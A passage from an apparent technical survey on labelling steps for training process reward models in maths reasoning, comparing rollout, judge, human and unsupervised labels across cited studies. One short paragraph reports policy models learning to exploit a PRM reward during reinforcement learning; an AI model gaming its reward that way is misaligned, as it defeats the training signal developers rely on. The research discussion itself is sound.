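If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from a correct step only one time in ten, a hard label based on eight continuations wrongly fails that step with probability $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. If the completer also recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the label wrongly passes that step with probability 0.57. The number of successful continuations has the same distribution in both cases, so no cut-off can distinguish the two steps.

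| Chance of success from the step | Marked correct, 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For a wrong step, each percentage is the chance of a false pass. For a correct step, the chance of a false failure is 100% minus that percentage. Sampling more continuations passes more of the correct steps in hard problems, but also more of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate as they sampled more. They attributed the decline to false passes.

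The risk of a false failure also grows with each correct step, because a labeller looking for the first error stops at the first step with no successes. Suppose a solution to a hard problem starts with three correct steps, and the completer has a 0.1 chance of success from each. If each step has a 0.57 chance of getting at least one success, all three pass only $0.57^3$ of the time, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the training set labels one of these correct steps as an error.

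Soft labels aren't all-or-nothing, but they have a sampling error of $\sqrt{v(1-v)/n}$, where $v$ is the chance of success and $n$ is the number of continuations. At $v = 0.5$ with eight continuations, the error is about 0.18, so labels of 3/8 and 5/8 could easily come from the same chance of success. More continuations reduce this error but don't fix the larger flaw, which is that a correct step in a hard problem would still have a label near 0.1.

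A PRM trained on rollout labels can learn to score incorrect steps too high and correct steps too low. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a solution that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. One such PRM gave that step 88.9 out of 100, but gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

### Noise measured against human labels

Several teams have compared rollout labels with human ones. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ProcessBench for this and counted a solution as mislabelled unless the rollout labels marked the first error at exactly the same step as the experts did.

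| Study | What people had labelled | Completer | Share of rollout labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 160 steps, GSM8K | LLaMA2-70B | 86% |
| *Athena* | Steps from 50 PRM800K problems | Mistral-7B | 78.2% |
| *Athena* | Steps from 50 PRM800K problems | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% |
| *Noise-aware Learning* | Steps from PRM800K's test set | Seven Qwen models | 61.0–66.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | Whole solutions, ProcessBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% |
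| Ding and colleagues | Whole solutions, ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.2% |

The last two rows look much worse partly because they concern whole solutions. If each label in an eight-step solution were right 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of such solutions would have all eight labels correct.

The 86% figure probably overstates how accurate rollout labels are in general. GSM8K is easy, and the completer had trained on a dataset built from the same questions it was being tested on. When Wang and colleagues left those questions out of its training, the labels got markedly worse. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance, which isn't always possible. Rollouts still did better than the older automatic methods they tried, which compare each step with a reference solution. With a 13-billion-parameter completer, rollout labels were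 85.0% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the best older method.

Agreement with human labels was much lower on the PRM800K test set than in *Athena*, and stronger completers didn't help. A general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, and a mathematical one with 1.5 billion matched them on 66.5%. In PRM800K as a whole, 73% of steps are correct, so approving every step would match the human labels 73% of the time. The test steps may have a different mix, but these hard labels clearly carry limited information. The gap from *Athena*'s figures is too large for the completers alone to explain. *Athena* used only 50 problems, and its sample may have contained easier steps.

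Ding and colleagues also examined whether the labels put errors too early or too late. They had each completer attempt every ProcessBench problem 16 times from scratch and called its success rate on a problem "self-confidence". Labels that put the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. Labels that put it too late clustered on problems the completer usually solved for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but were spread more evenly for Llama. On problems that the completers usually solved, misplaced labels most often fell shortly after the true error. We would expect this pattern if false failures come from the completer's weakness and false passes come from its recovery from errors.

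### Discounting recoveries

To reduce false passes, the noise-aware study uses a prompted Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If one does, that continuation no longer counts as a success. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, depending on the completer, and a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the best result to 71.0%.

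This leaves about three in ten labels in conflict with the human labels. The check can't catch a compensating error like the one in the shirt problem, because no later step contains an explicit correction. It also doesn't fix labels that mark a correct step as wrong because the completer was too weak to finish the solution from there.

To reduce the remaining label noise, the team trained a PRM on the corrected labels and used it to score the steps it was trained on. They replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a threshold with that score. They repeated the training and replacement with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The paper argues that little noise is left after the first correction, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. That is hard to reconcile with its own agreement figures, but the method still worked. All three PRMs in the table were trained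 on the same 128,000 solutions.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting recoveries | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Nearly all the gain in F1 came from finding more errors. Averaged over the four subsets, the share of first errors that the PRM located rose from 20% to 47%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted rose only from 71% to 74%.

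Because of the noise, best-of-8 selection with the uncorrected PRM was less accurate than taking the solver's single most likely answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. After both corrections, the PRM did about as well as a majority vote, at 75.8%.

The improvement also depends on another language model, because the correction relies on its reading of the continuations. These labels are therefore a mixture of rollout and judge labels.

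### Matching problems to the completer

SCAN does not need an outside judge. Ding and colleagues label only problems that the completer usually solves, because a failure on one of these is better evidence of a bad step than of a weak completer. They treat every step as correct in solutions that reach the right answer, and sample continuations only for solutions that reach a wrong one. Luo and colleagues had already removed problems that were too hard or too easy for their model, to reduce both kinds of mistake.

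SCAN then adjusts the labels near the suspected error. If $u$ is the completer's success rate from scratch, the label becomes

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t/n}{u},\; 1\right)$$

A completer that solves a problem in 80% of attempts and succeeds in four of eight continuations from a given step gives that step a label of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A weaker completer that solves the problem in 40% of attempts and succeeds in two of eight continuations also gives 0.625 (0.25/0.4). Dividing by $u$, the completer's solve rate on the problem, makes the label depend less on which completer is used. Only the two steps before the first step with no successful continuations get this fraction, because the real error often comes slightly before that step. Earlier steps get a label of 1.

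On ProcessBench, the share of mislabelled solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of that drop probably comes from leaving out the hard problems, where the labels were worst.

SCAN reports a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model prompted to act as a judge, so the gain includes whatever ordinary rollout labels could have taught it. A fairer comparison is an experiment that also filtered both training sets using another model's verdicts (consensus filtering). With 100,000 samples in each set, the PRM scored 52.5 without SCAN's denoising and 60.8 with it. Best-of-8 accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

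On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, SCAN's best PRM accepted only 48% of correct solutions and the best PRM in the noise-aware study accepted 61%, while a PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 87%. False failures in the training labels would produce this pattern. But SCAN had removed most of the problems where false failures occur, so a lack of hard problems in its training set may contribute just as much to its PRM's low acceptance rate.

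In a sample of 60 errors, the PRM also handled calculation errors better (15 of 20 correct) than logical errors (9 of 20) or misunderstandings of a concept or formula (10 of 20).

Selecting problems doesn't correct wrong reference answers, which cause a completer to be marked wrong even when it reasons correctly. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic maths problems from another collection, performance dropped significantly. They suspected that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

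### Requiring two completers to agree

*Athena* keeps only the steps to which its weak and strong completers give the same hard label, and 94.1% of those labels matched the human ones. Because the labels are yes-or-no, exactly one completer is right whenever the two disagree. If all three percentages cover the same steps, the completers must have agreed on about 70% of them, and the filter discards the rest.

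The filter discards steps on which the two completers disagree, and these are likely to be the most instructive. Typically, only the strong completer succeeds, because the step is either correct but hard to build on or wrong but recoverable. The filter also keeps any labeling error that both completers share, such as a false step labeled correct because both recover from it.

For training, the team used Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters on problems that mostly involve pictures. They compared PRMs by best-of-8 accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems. A PRM trained on 5,000 samples scored 74.1% when the samples were ones on which the completers agreed, and 73.1% when they were chosen at random. A majority vote scored 71.6%.

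*Athena* also reports that a PRM trained on 5,000 filtered samples scored 75.2%, about the same as the 75.5% for one trained on 300,000 ordinary samples. Both PRMs started from an ORM already trained on about 600,000 outcome labels. Starting from the same ORM, a PRM trained on 5,000 random samples reached 73.6%, even without the extra weight on wrong steps used for the other two. Most of the performance therefore didn't depend on the filter, and the similar scores are as much evidence that the other 295,000 samples added little as that the filter helped.

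### Modelling the uncertainty in the count

A label of 0.5 can come from one success in two continuations or eight in sixteen, and the second is much better evidence. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM called BetaPRM to predict the chance of success along with a measure of how much to trust that prediction.

For each step, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. Together they define a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of $v$. The probability of seeing $c$ successes in $n$ continuations is then

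$$P(c \mid n) = \binom{n}{c} \frac{B\big(c + \mu\kappa,\; n - c + (1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa\big)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Training raises the probability of the counts in the data. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, every count from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, which amounts to admitting ignorance. With $\kappa = 100$, the model expects a count near $n/2$ and incurs a large loss if it is far off. An extra penalty discourages a high $\kappa$ when $\mu$ is far from the observed success rate.

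For a fixed $n$, the cross-entropy loss on soft labels is proportional to the binomial log-likelihood of the count, apart from a constant, so on average it is lowest at the true chance of success. Li and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they argue that ordinary training forces a PRM to fit sampling noise. Their method's real addition is $\kappa$, which an ordinary PRM cannot represent.

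BetaPRM and a standard PRM were both trained on a visual reasoning dataset with 16 continuations per step, then used to choose among 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM beat the standard PRM by 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on the base model. The standard PRM chose by average step score alone, while BetaPRM also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain reflects both the new training and a new selection rule. A further procedure stopped sampling once one solution was reliably ahead, which cut token use by up to 33.57% compared with always sampling 16 solutions and still improved accuracy.

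Li and colleagues claim only that BetaPRM preserves the standard PRM's ability to find wrong steps. This is expected, because BetaPRM's target is still the chance of success, and a PRM can correctly predict with high confidence that a completer will reach the correct answer from a false step.

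## Labels given by another model

Rollout labels require a known answer and several continuations for each step tested. A prompted language model, or judge, can label steps without either, but its labels depend on which errors it detects.

### What the judge reads and returns

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as their judge. They gave it the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, but no reference answer. They told it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the judge finds an error, it must describe it, suggest a correction and stop. The last paragraph analysed is then labelled wrong and all the earlier ones correct. In the flawed shirt solution, the judge stops after the first line if it works out that 25% of 40 is 10.

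In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained an evaluator for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They gave their judge, QwQ-32B, the full record of searches and reasoning together with the correct answer. It labelled every step, including those after a mistake, because a better search can make up for a failed one. A step counted as bad unless it made a verifiable contribution to the answer.

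A judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same solution, so developers sometimes run it several times and take a majority vote on the whole solution or on each step. Another option is meta-critique, in which the judge critiques its first check and then revises it.

Voting corrects a judge's occasional mistakes but makes its habitual ones more consistent, so it helps only if the judge is usually right. If 15 independent checks each have a 60% chance of being right about a step, the majority is right 79% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 21% of the time.

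### Whether a trained evaluator can beat its judge

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce another's outputs. Training a PRM on judge labels is an example, because the loss is lowest when the PRM predicts the judge's verdicts, whether or not they are true. If $x$ is the problem and the solution up to the current step, the score that minimizes the loss is

$$r^*(x) = \Pr(\text{judge approves the step} \mid x)$$

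The PRM can still end up more accurate than the judge. Suppose the judge approves 30% of the steps that contain a common algebra slip. A PRM that can detect the slip learns to score those steps near 0.3, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it rejects them all. But if the judge approves 70% of them, the PRM learns to score them near 0.7 and accepts them all.

Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on unfiltered labels from a judge model, and it did worse than the judge. The table gives the share of first errors located and the share of correct solutions accepted.

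| ProcessBench subset | Judge, 72 billion parameters | PRM trained on its labels, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% / 96.9% | 44.0% / 99.0% |
| MATH | 46.3% / 93.1% | 33.5% / 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% / 92.6% | 24.7% / 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% / 90.9% | 22.3% / 95.4% |
| Average F1 | 61.2 | 46.5 |

The PRM was more lenient than its judge on every subset. It may have learned to always accept certain kinds of error that the judge usually missed. But the PRM was a tenth of the judge's size and gave its scores without writing an analysis, and either difference could also explain the gap.

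The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM did beat the judge, with an F1 of 73.5. In best-of-8, it also chose a right answer on 67.6% of problems, compared with 65.5% for choosing the solution with the largest share of steps approved by the judge. However, the team had filtered the PRM's training labels using rollouts, which drew on known answers that the judge was not given, so the result doesn't show that distillation alone can produce an evaluator better than its judge.

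### Consensus filtering

The filter keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge labels agree on where the error is. Zhang and colleagues first tried it on 860,000 samples, each with eight continuations per step and a verdict from the judge. The filter kept about 40% of the samples.

| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
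| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollout and judge agree | 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7% |

Filtering improved on rollout labels by about 6 points but only matched judge labels. Filtering requires the judge to read every solution, so a developer who filters already has the judge labels. Adding rollouts to those labels did not improve accuracy, but it cut the training set by more than half.

The gain was much larger on a second set, which the filter cut from 3 million samples to 1.5 million.

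| Rollout labels | F1 before | F1 after | Best-of-8 before | Best-of-8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Increasing the unfiltered data from 860,000 to 3 million samples made almost no difference to F1, while increasing the filtered data from 350,000 to 1.5 million raised it from 46.3 to 66.5. More data may help only once the labels are clean enough, but the two sets also seem to differ in which models wrote the solutions. The comparison on the larger set includes no PRM trained on judge labels alone, so it can't show how much the rollouts contributed.

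### What agreement removes and what it loses

Two unreliable labels can be combined into a fairly reliable one if their errors differ. Suppose the rollout labels locate the error correctly in 50% of solutions and the judge in 60%, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over five wrong verdicts. Both are then right on 30% of solutions, and they agree on the same wrong verdict for $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 4%. A filter that keeps only the solutions on which they agree therefore keeps 34%, and 88% of those have the right label.

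Real mistakes aren't so evenly spread, but the results on OlympiadBench suggest that the two sources do fail differently on hard problems.

| PRM | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, 860,000 samples | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge labels, 860,000 samples | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Released PRM, filtered labels | 55.7% | 85.5% |

The PRM trained on rollout labels rejected most correct solutions, probably because weak completers had caused many correct steps in its training data to be labeled wrong. The PRM trained on judge labels accepted nearly all the correct solutions but located only about a quarter of the errors. If a rollout label marks a correct step as wrong, a lenient judge will usually label it correct, and the filter will drop the solution because the labels differ.

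Filtering can drop valuable solutions. It keeps a correct solution to a hard problem only if the completer reaches the answer at least once from every step, and a solution with a subtle error only if the judge notices the error or both sources miss it. The filtered set should therefore contain fewer hard problems and fewer subtle errors marked as errors. The released PRM's results on OlympiadBench suggest that enough hard material remained, although more might have helped.

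Filtering also can't remove mistakes that both sources make. In the flawed shirt solution, the hard rollout labels probably show no error. If the judge also misses the 8, the solution enters the training set as correct. ProcessBench contains many solutions like this, with a wrong step but a right answer. The PRM trained on judge labels located the first error in 26.2% of them, and the released PRM in 53.9%. Filtering and the larger dataset together seem to have helped even here, but the released PRM still failed to locate almost half of these errors.

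### Why hard labels gained more

Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving many correct steps labels below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to separate them from wrong ones. They add that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success.

A more specific reason may be that the filter compares only the location of the error, so it cleans the hard labels much more thoroughly than the soft ones. For example, if three of eight continuations succeed from a correct step, its hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.375. The judge agrees with the hard label that the step is correct, so the solution can stay, but the soft label remains 0.375.

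The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team trained with cross-entropy on hard labels and with squared error on soft ones. Luo and colleagues, who didn't use a judge to filter the labels, had found soft labels better, so hard labels may be better only after filtering.

The team also varied how many continuations had to succeed for a step to get a hard label of "correct". On the unfiltered 3 million samples, F1 was 40.2 when one success was enough and fell to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed. Evidently, labeling more of the correct steps as wrong did more harm than catching more of the wrong steps did good.

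### Repeated checks instead of known answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to replace known answers with repeated checks by a model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems, and Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times. For each solution, they took the majority verdict on every step, then randomly chose one written check that matched all those verdicts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these checks.

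One PRM was trained to write only its verdict on each step, and another was trained to explain each verdict before giving it. The table gives their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | Verdicts only | Explanations first |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Judge given the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
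| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step worked slightly better than showing the judge the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer made the judge focus too much on the outcome. The judge approved flawed steps when the final answer was correct and rejected sound steps when it was wrong. Showing the judge the answer still gave better labels than a single check without it, so voting among judges that can see the answer might work even better.

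The paper compares these PRMs favourably with GPT-4o, which scored 61.9, but the labels came from Qwen3-32B, which was probably better at the task than the PRMs trained on them. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 71.6 for the smaller Qwen3-14B.

Another experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, so the same model wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the base for the PRM. Voting on each step raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. The labels can therefore improve without a stronger judge, although the method still requires 16 checks per solution.

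The team also used the PRMs as rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems. The solver reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks with the PRM that explained its verdicts, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from known answers. The PRM that wrote only verdicts led to 44.1% despite its higher F1, so a PRM that is better at finding errors is evidently not always a better reward.

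### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither known answers nor written verdicts. They put a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to that sign. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. If there is no error, the score is the sum of the plus terms for all the steps. For the shirt solution, suppose the model gives a minus after step 1 a probability of 0.6, and a plus after each later step a probability of 0.9. An error at step 1 scores $\log 0.6$, about −0.5, while no error scores $\log 0.4 + 2\log 0.9$, about −1.1. An error at step 1 is therefore the more plausible reading.

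A simple judge can choose the error position with the highest score. The new method scores several solutions in one long text, so that the solutions already marked serve as examples for the next. A PRM that starts from the same Qwen model proposes an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to propose sets of positions with a high joint score. Without a correction, the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution in the group had the same label, regardless of where the errors were.

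| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, scoring each solution separately | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM trained on joint scores | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The PRM clearly beat this judge, but the judge couldn't reason in words before choosing a sign. When the same Qwen model wrote out a single check of each solution, the PRM that Rahman and colleagues trained on those checks averaged 61.8, compared with about 48 for the PRM trained on joint scores. The two teams used different training problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that written checks supply better labels than probabilities alone.

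The method also benefited indirectly from human work. Gadetsky and colleagues removed the labels from PRM800K but kept its solutions. Lightman's team had selected many of those solutions using known answers and PRMs trained on human labels. A developer who starts with unselected solutions might get worse results.

In best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM chose a correct answer on 60.1% of problems, compared with 60.0% for a PRM with the same setup but trained on PRM800K's labels. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguished them.

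The supervised and unsupervised PRMs differed more as rewards for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit the supervised PRM within 50 training iterations, which made the run unusable, but it trained to the end with the unsupervised one. Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to exploit both. The team couldn't fully explain the difference, and acknowledged that the unsupervised PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

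### Judge labels checked by people

The audits of these labels are small, and the researchers who built the datasets carried them out.

| Judge | Material | Checked by | Steps on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one check | 788 steps in 75 maths solutions | Rahman and colleagues | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 checks with a vote on each step | The same steps | Rahman and colleagues | 89% |
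| QwQ-32B | 50 records of search and reasoning | Kim and colleagues | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 499 steps from such records | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.6% |

In the maths audit, the annotators didn't see the judge's labels. Taking a majority vote of 16 checks by the judge more than halved its disagreement with the annotators, to 11% of steps. If each check were right 76% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right on about 98% of steps, so the judge probably makes the same mistake on some steps almost every time. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from ambiguous steps or errors by the annotators.

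Even with 89% agreement per step, many solutions will also have at least one doubtful label. The solutions averaged about 10.5 steps, so if the disagreements were scattered at random, only about 29% of solutions would have none. Disagreements probably cluster, so the real share of solutions without any should be higher.

Kim and colleagues got the 84% agreement figure by applying the judge's criteria to 50 records. They don't say whether they could see the judge's labels at the time. The judge labeled 64% of the steps in its full dataset good. If Kim and colleagues approved steps at the same rate, chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.65.

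Kim and colleagues' larger audit compared two models, Claude and QwQ, so it can't reveal mistakes that both make. The models agreed on 91% of final answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of reasoning steps, where kappa was 0.12. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement on reasoning steps to the difficulty of judging whether a thought adds useful information. These steps made up only 0.5% of their training data, so this probably had little effect on their evaluator. In maths solutions, nearly every step is a reasoning step, but a judge usually has the clearer task of deciding whether the step is true.

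### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how readily they accept a step. Zhou and colleagues call a judge under-critical when it misses an error and over-critical when it rejects a correct solution. They tested several judges on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and on Hard2Verify, the collection of solutions to recent competition problems. Each cell gives the share of first errors the judge located and the share of correct solutions it accepted.

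| Judge | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.0% / 88.0% | 4.4% / 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.5% / 83.4% | 10.1% / 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (with extended reasoning on Hard2Verify only) | 53.8% / 73.4% | 12.8% / 94.0% |

On Hard2Verify, all three judges missed most of the errors. A PRM trained on labels like theirs would learn to accept most of the flawed solutions too.

Prompting models to check more strictly had uneven results. On MATH, a prompt that told Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical raised the share of errors it located from 14.5% to 18.0%, but cut its acceptance of correct solutions from 84.2% to 58.4%. The same prompt improved both figures for Qwen3-8B. The team also found that a prompt tuned for one benchmark didn't work well on the other.

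Voting did little to reduce leniency on the hardest material, since it can't help much when a judge misses an error on nearly every attempt. With a stricter prompt and eight votes, Qwen3-8B accepted 92.1% of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify, up from 78.6% with one check, but it located only 18.8% of the errors, up from 18.0%.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for this leaning inside the model. They had the judge check 500 flawed solutions 16 times each, and kept those where it sometimes located the error and sometimes accepted the whole solution. They then calculated the average difference between the two cases in the judge's hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at each token. They took these from the paragraph break just before the judge discussed the wrong step. Adding this average difference to the hidden states during new checks made the judge stricter. On MATH,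 it reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%. A vector built in the same way from correct solutions reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%.

The change takes effect before the judge writes about a step, so the judge may already lean towards a verdict when it begins its analysis. The analysis can then justify that verdict instead of producing it. Keeping only labels with detailed explanations may therefore improve reliability less than a developer would expect from the detail.

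Making every check stricter also caused more false rejections. The team's final method first estimates whether a solution is correct, then adjusts the judge's strictness accordingly. On ProcessBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3. Four votes gave about the same score but took four times the computation.

### Shared errors and persuasive steps

A judge is most likely to miss an error that it would make itself. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models too readily accepted their own solutions and those of related models. Weak judges also overrated the work of stronger solvers. In the maths experiments on consensus filtering and repeated checks, the solvers, the judges and the completers used for filtering were all Qwen models, so a mistake common to the family could pass both the rollouts and the judge. A judge from another family might catch some of these mistakes,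 but not those that most language models share.

A judge can also accept a wrong step because it looks like ordinary working. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a solution simplifies $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$, when the correct result is $x + 59$. Qwen3-8B repeated the solution's working and approved the step. When the researchers made the model stricter, it redid the calculation and found the error. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain the wrong label.

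## The label sources compared on mathematical solutions

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their rollout labels chose better solutions than one trained on human labels. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on human labels was much better at finding errors than one trained on their own rollout labels, but slightly worse at choosing solutions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different abilities and the datasets differ in much more than their labels.

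### Math-Shepherd against PRM800K

Wang and colleagues compared process reward models (PRMs) trained on the two kinds of label, using best-of-N selection on MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels did better than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. They showed the gap in a chart but did not state its size.

The Math-Shepherd paper gives two reasons for this result. First, GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, which differ from the solutions of the open LLaMA models that the PRMs had to choose among. Second, the Math-Shepherd dataset is, by the paper's count, four times as large as PRM800K. That ratio is about right for solutions, since Math-Shepherd has roughly 440,000 and the full release of PRM800K about 100,000. But Zhang's team counted 264,000 samples in PRM800K, which would make Math-Shepherd only 1.7 times as large.

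Both reasons concern the solutions, not who labelled them. If they are correct, the experiment shows that a large dataset from a similar solver can beat a smaller one from a different solver, even if the larger dataset's labels are worse.

Zhang and colleagues later trained PRMs on the same two datasets, starting from the same Qwen model. They had the PRMs choose among solutions by that model and by a larger Qwen model. Neither model had written any of the solutions in the datasets.

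| Test | Math-Shepherd | PRM800K | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, solver with 7 billion parameters | 64.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Best-of-64, same solver, harder mix of benchmarks | 54.9% | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| Best-of-8, solver with 72 billion parameters | 69.5% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

Math-Shepherd's advantage disappeared. This fits the idea that the advantage had come from its training solutions matching the solver, although the PRMs' base model had also changed. Neither dataset produced a PRM that beat a majority vote.

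### Four PRMs from one base model

Zhang and colleagues also built their own rollout dataset of 860,000 samples and had a prompted judge relabel them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on each version, on Math-Shepherd and on PRM800K. For ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step, the last column of the table gives the share in which the PRM located the first wrong step.

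| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Errors located behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Rollout, the team's own | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

The PRM trained on human labels had the highest F1 by 10 points and used the fewest training samples. In best-of-8 selection, it scored a point below the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels. The four PRMs' scores spanned 27.6 points in F1 but only 1.6 points in best-of-8 accuracy, and all four were less accurate than a majority vote, which was right on 66.2% of problems.

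Tests of other PRMs had already given a similar result for finding errors. In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that a PRM they had trained on PRM800K outscored the publicly available PRMs on ProcessBench, most of which were trained on automatic labels. This comparison was less controlled because the PRMs had different base models. But the base model may matter less than expected. The PRM that Wang's team released scored 31.5, while the one that Zhang's team trained on Math-Shepherd's data, using a newer base model specialized in mathematics, scored 28.9.

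### Why the two measures disagree

In best-of-8, an evaluator can lose points by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Human checkers found wrong steps in 5.1% of the Qwen solver's correct-answer solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues argue that the PRM trained on their rollout labels scored well in best-of-8 partly because it accepted these flawed solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels lost points by rejecting them. They describe the trends on the two tests as completely opposite.

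Among three of the four PRMs, those with higher best-of-8 accuracy located fewer errors in solutions that reached the right answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd was an exception, since it located the fewest of these errors and also had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. The PRM that the team later released did better than all four on both tests, so a PRM can improve at both tasks together.

The last column of the table is also less reliable than it looks. It averages the four subsets of ProcessBench with equal weight, but GSM8K contributes only 7 of the 521 solutions. Getting one more GSM8K solution right or wrong moves the average by about 3.6 points, nearly the whole difference between the rollout and judge labels. When every solution counts equally, the PRM trained on human labels still located far more of these errors (about 33%) than the one trained on Math-Shepherd (about 4%).

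The best-of-8 results for each benchmark raise a further doubt about the explanation.

| Benchmark | Rollout labels (the team's own) | Judge labels | Human labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| MATH | 87.6% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| Minerva Math | 41.9% | 39.0% | 37.1% | 41.2% |
| GaoKao 2023 | 71.4% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
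| College Math | 48.2% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| MMLU STEM | 71.9% | 71.9% | 70.9% | 73.8% |

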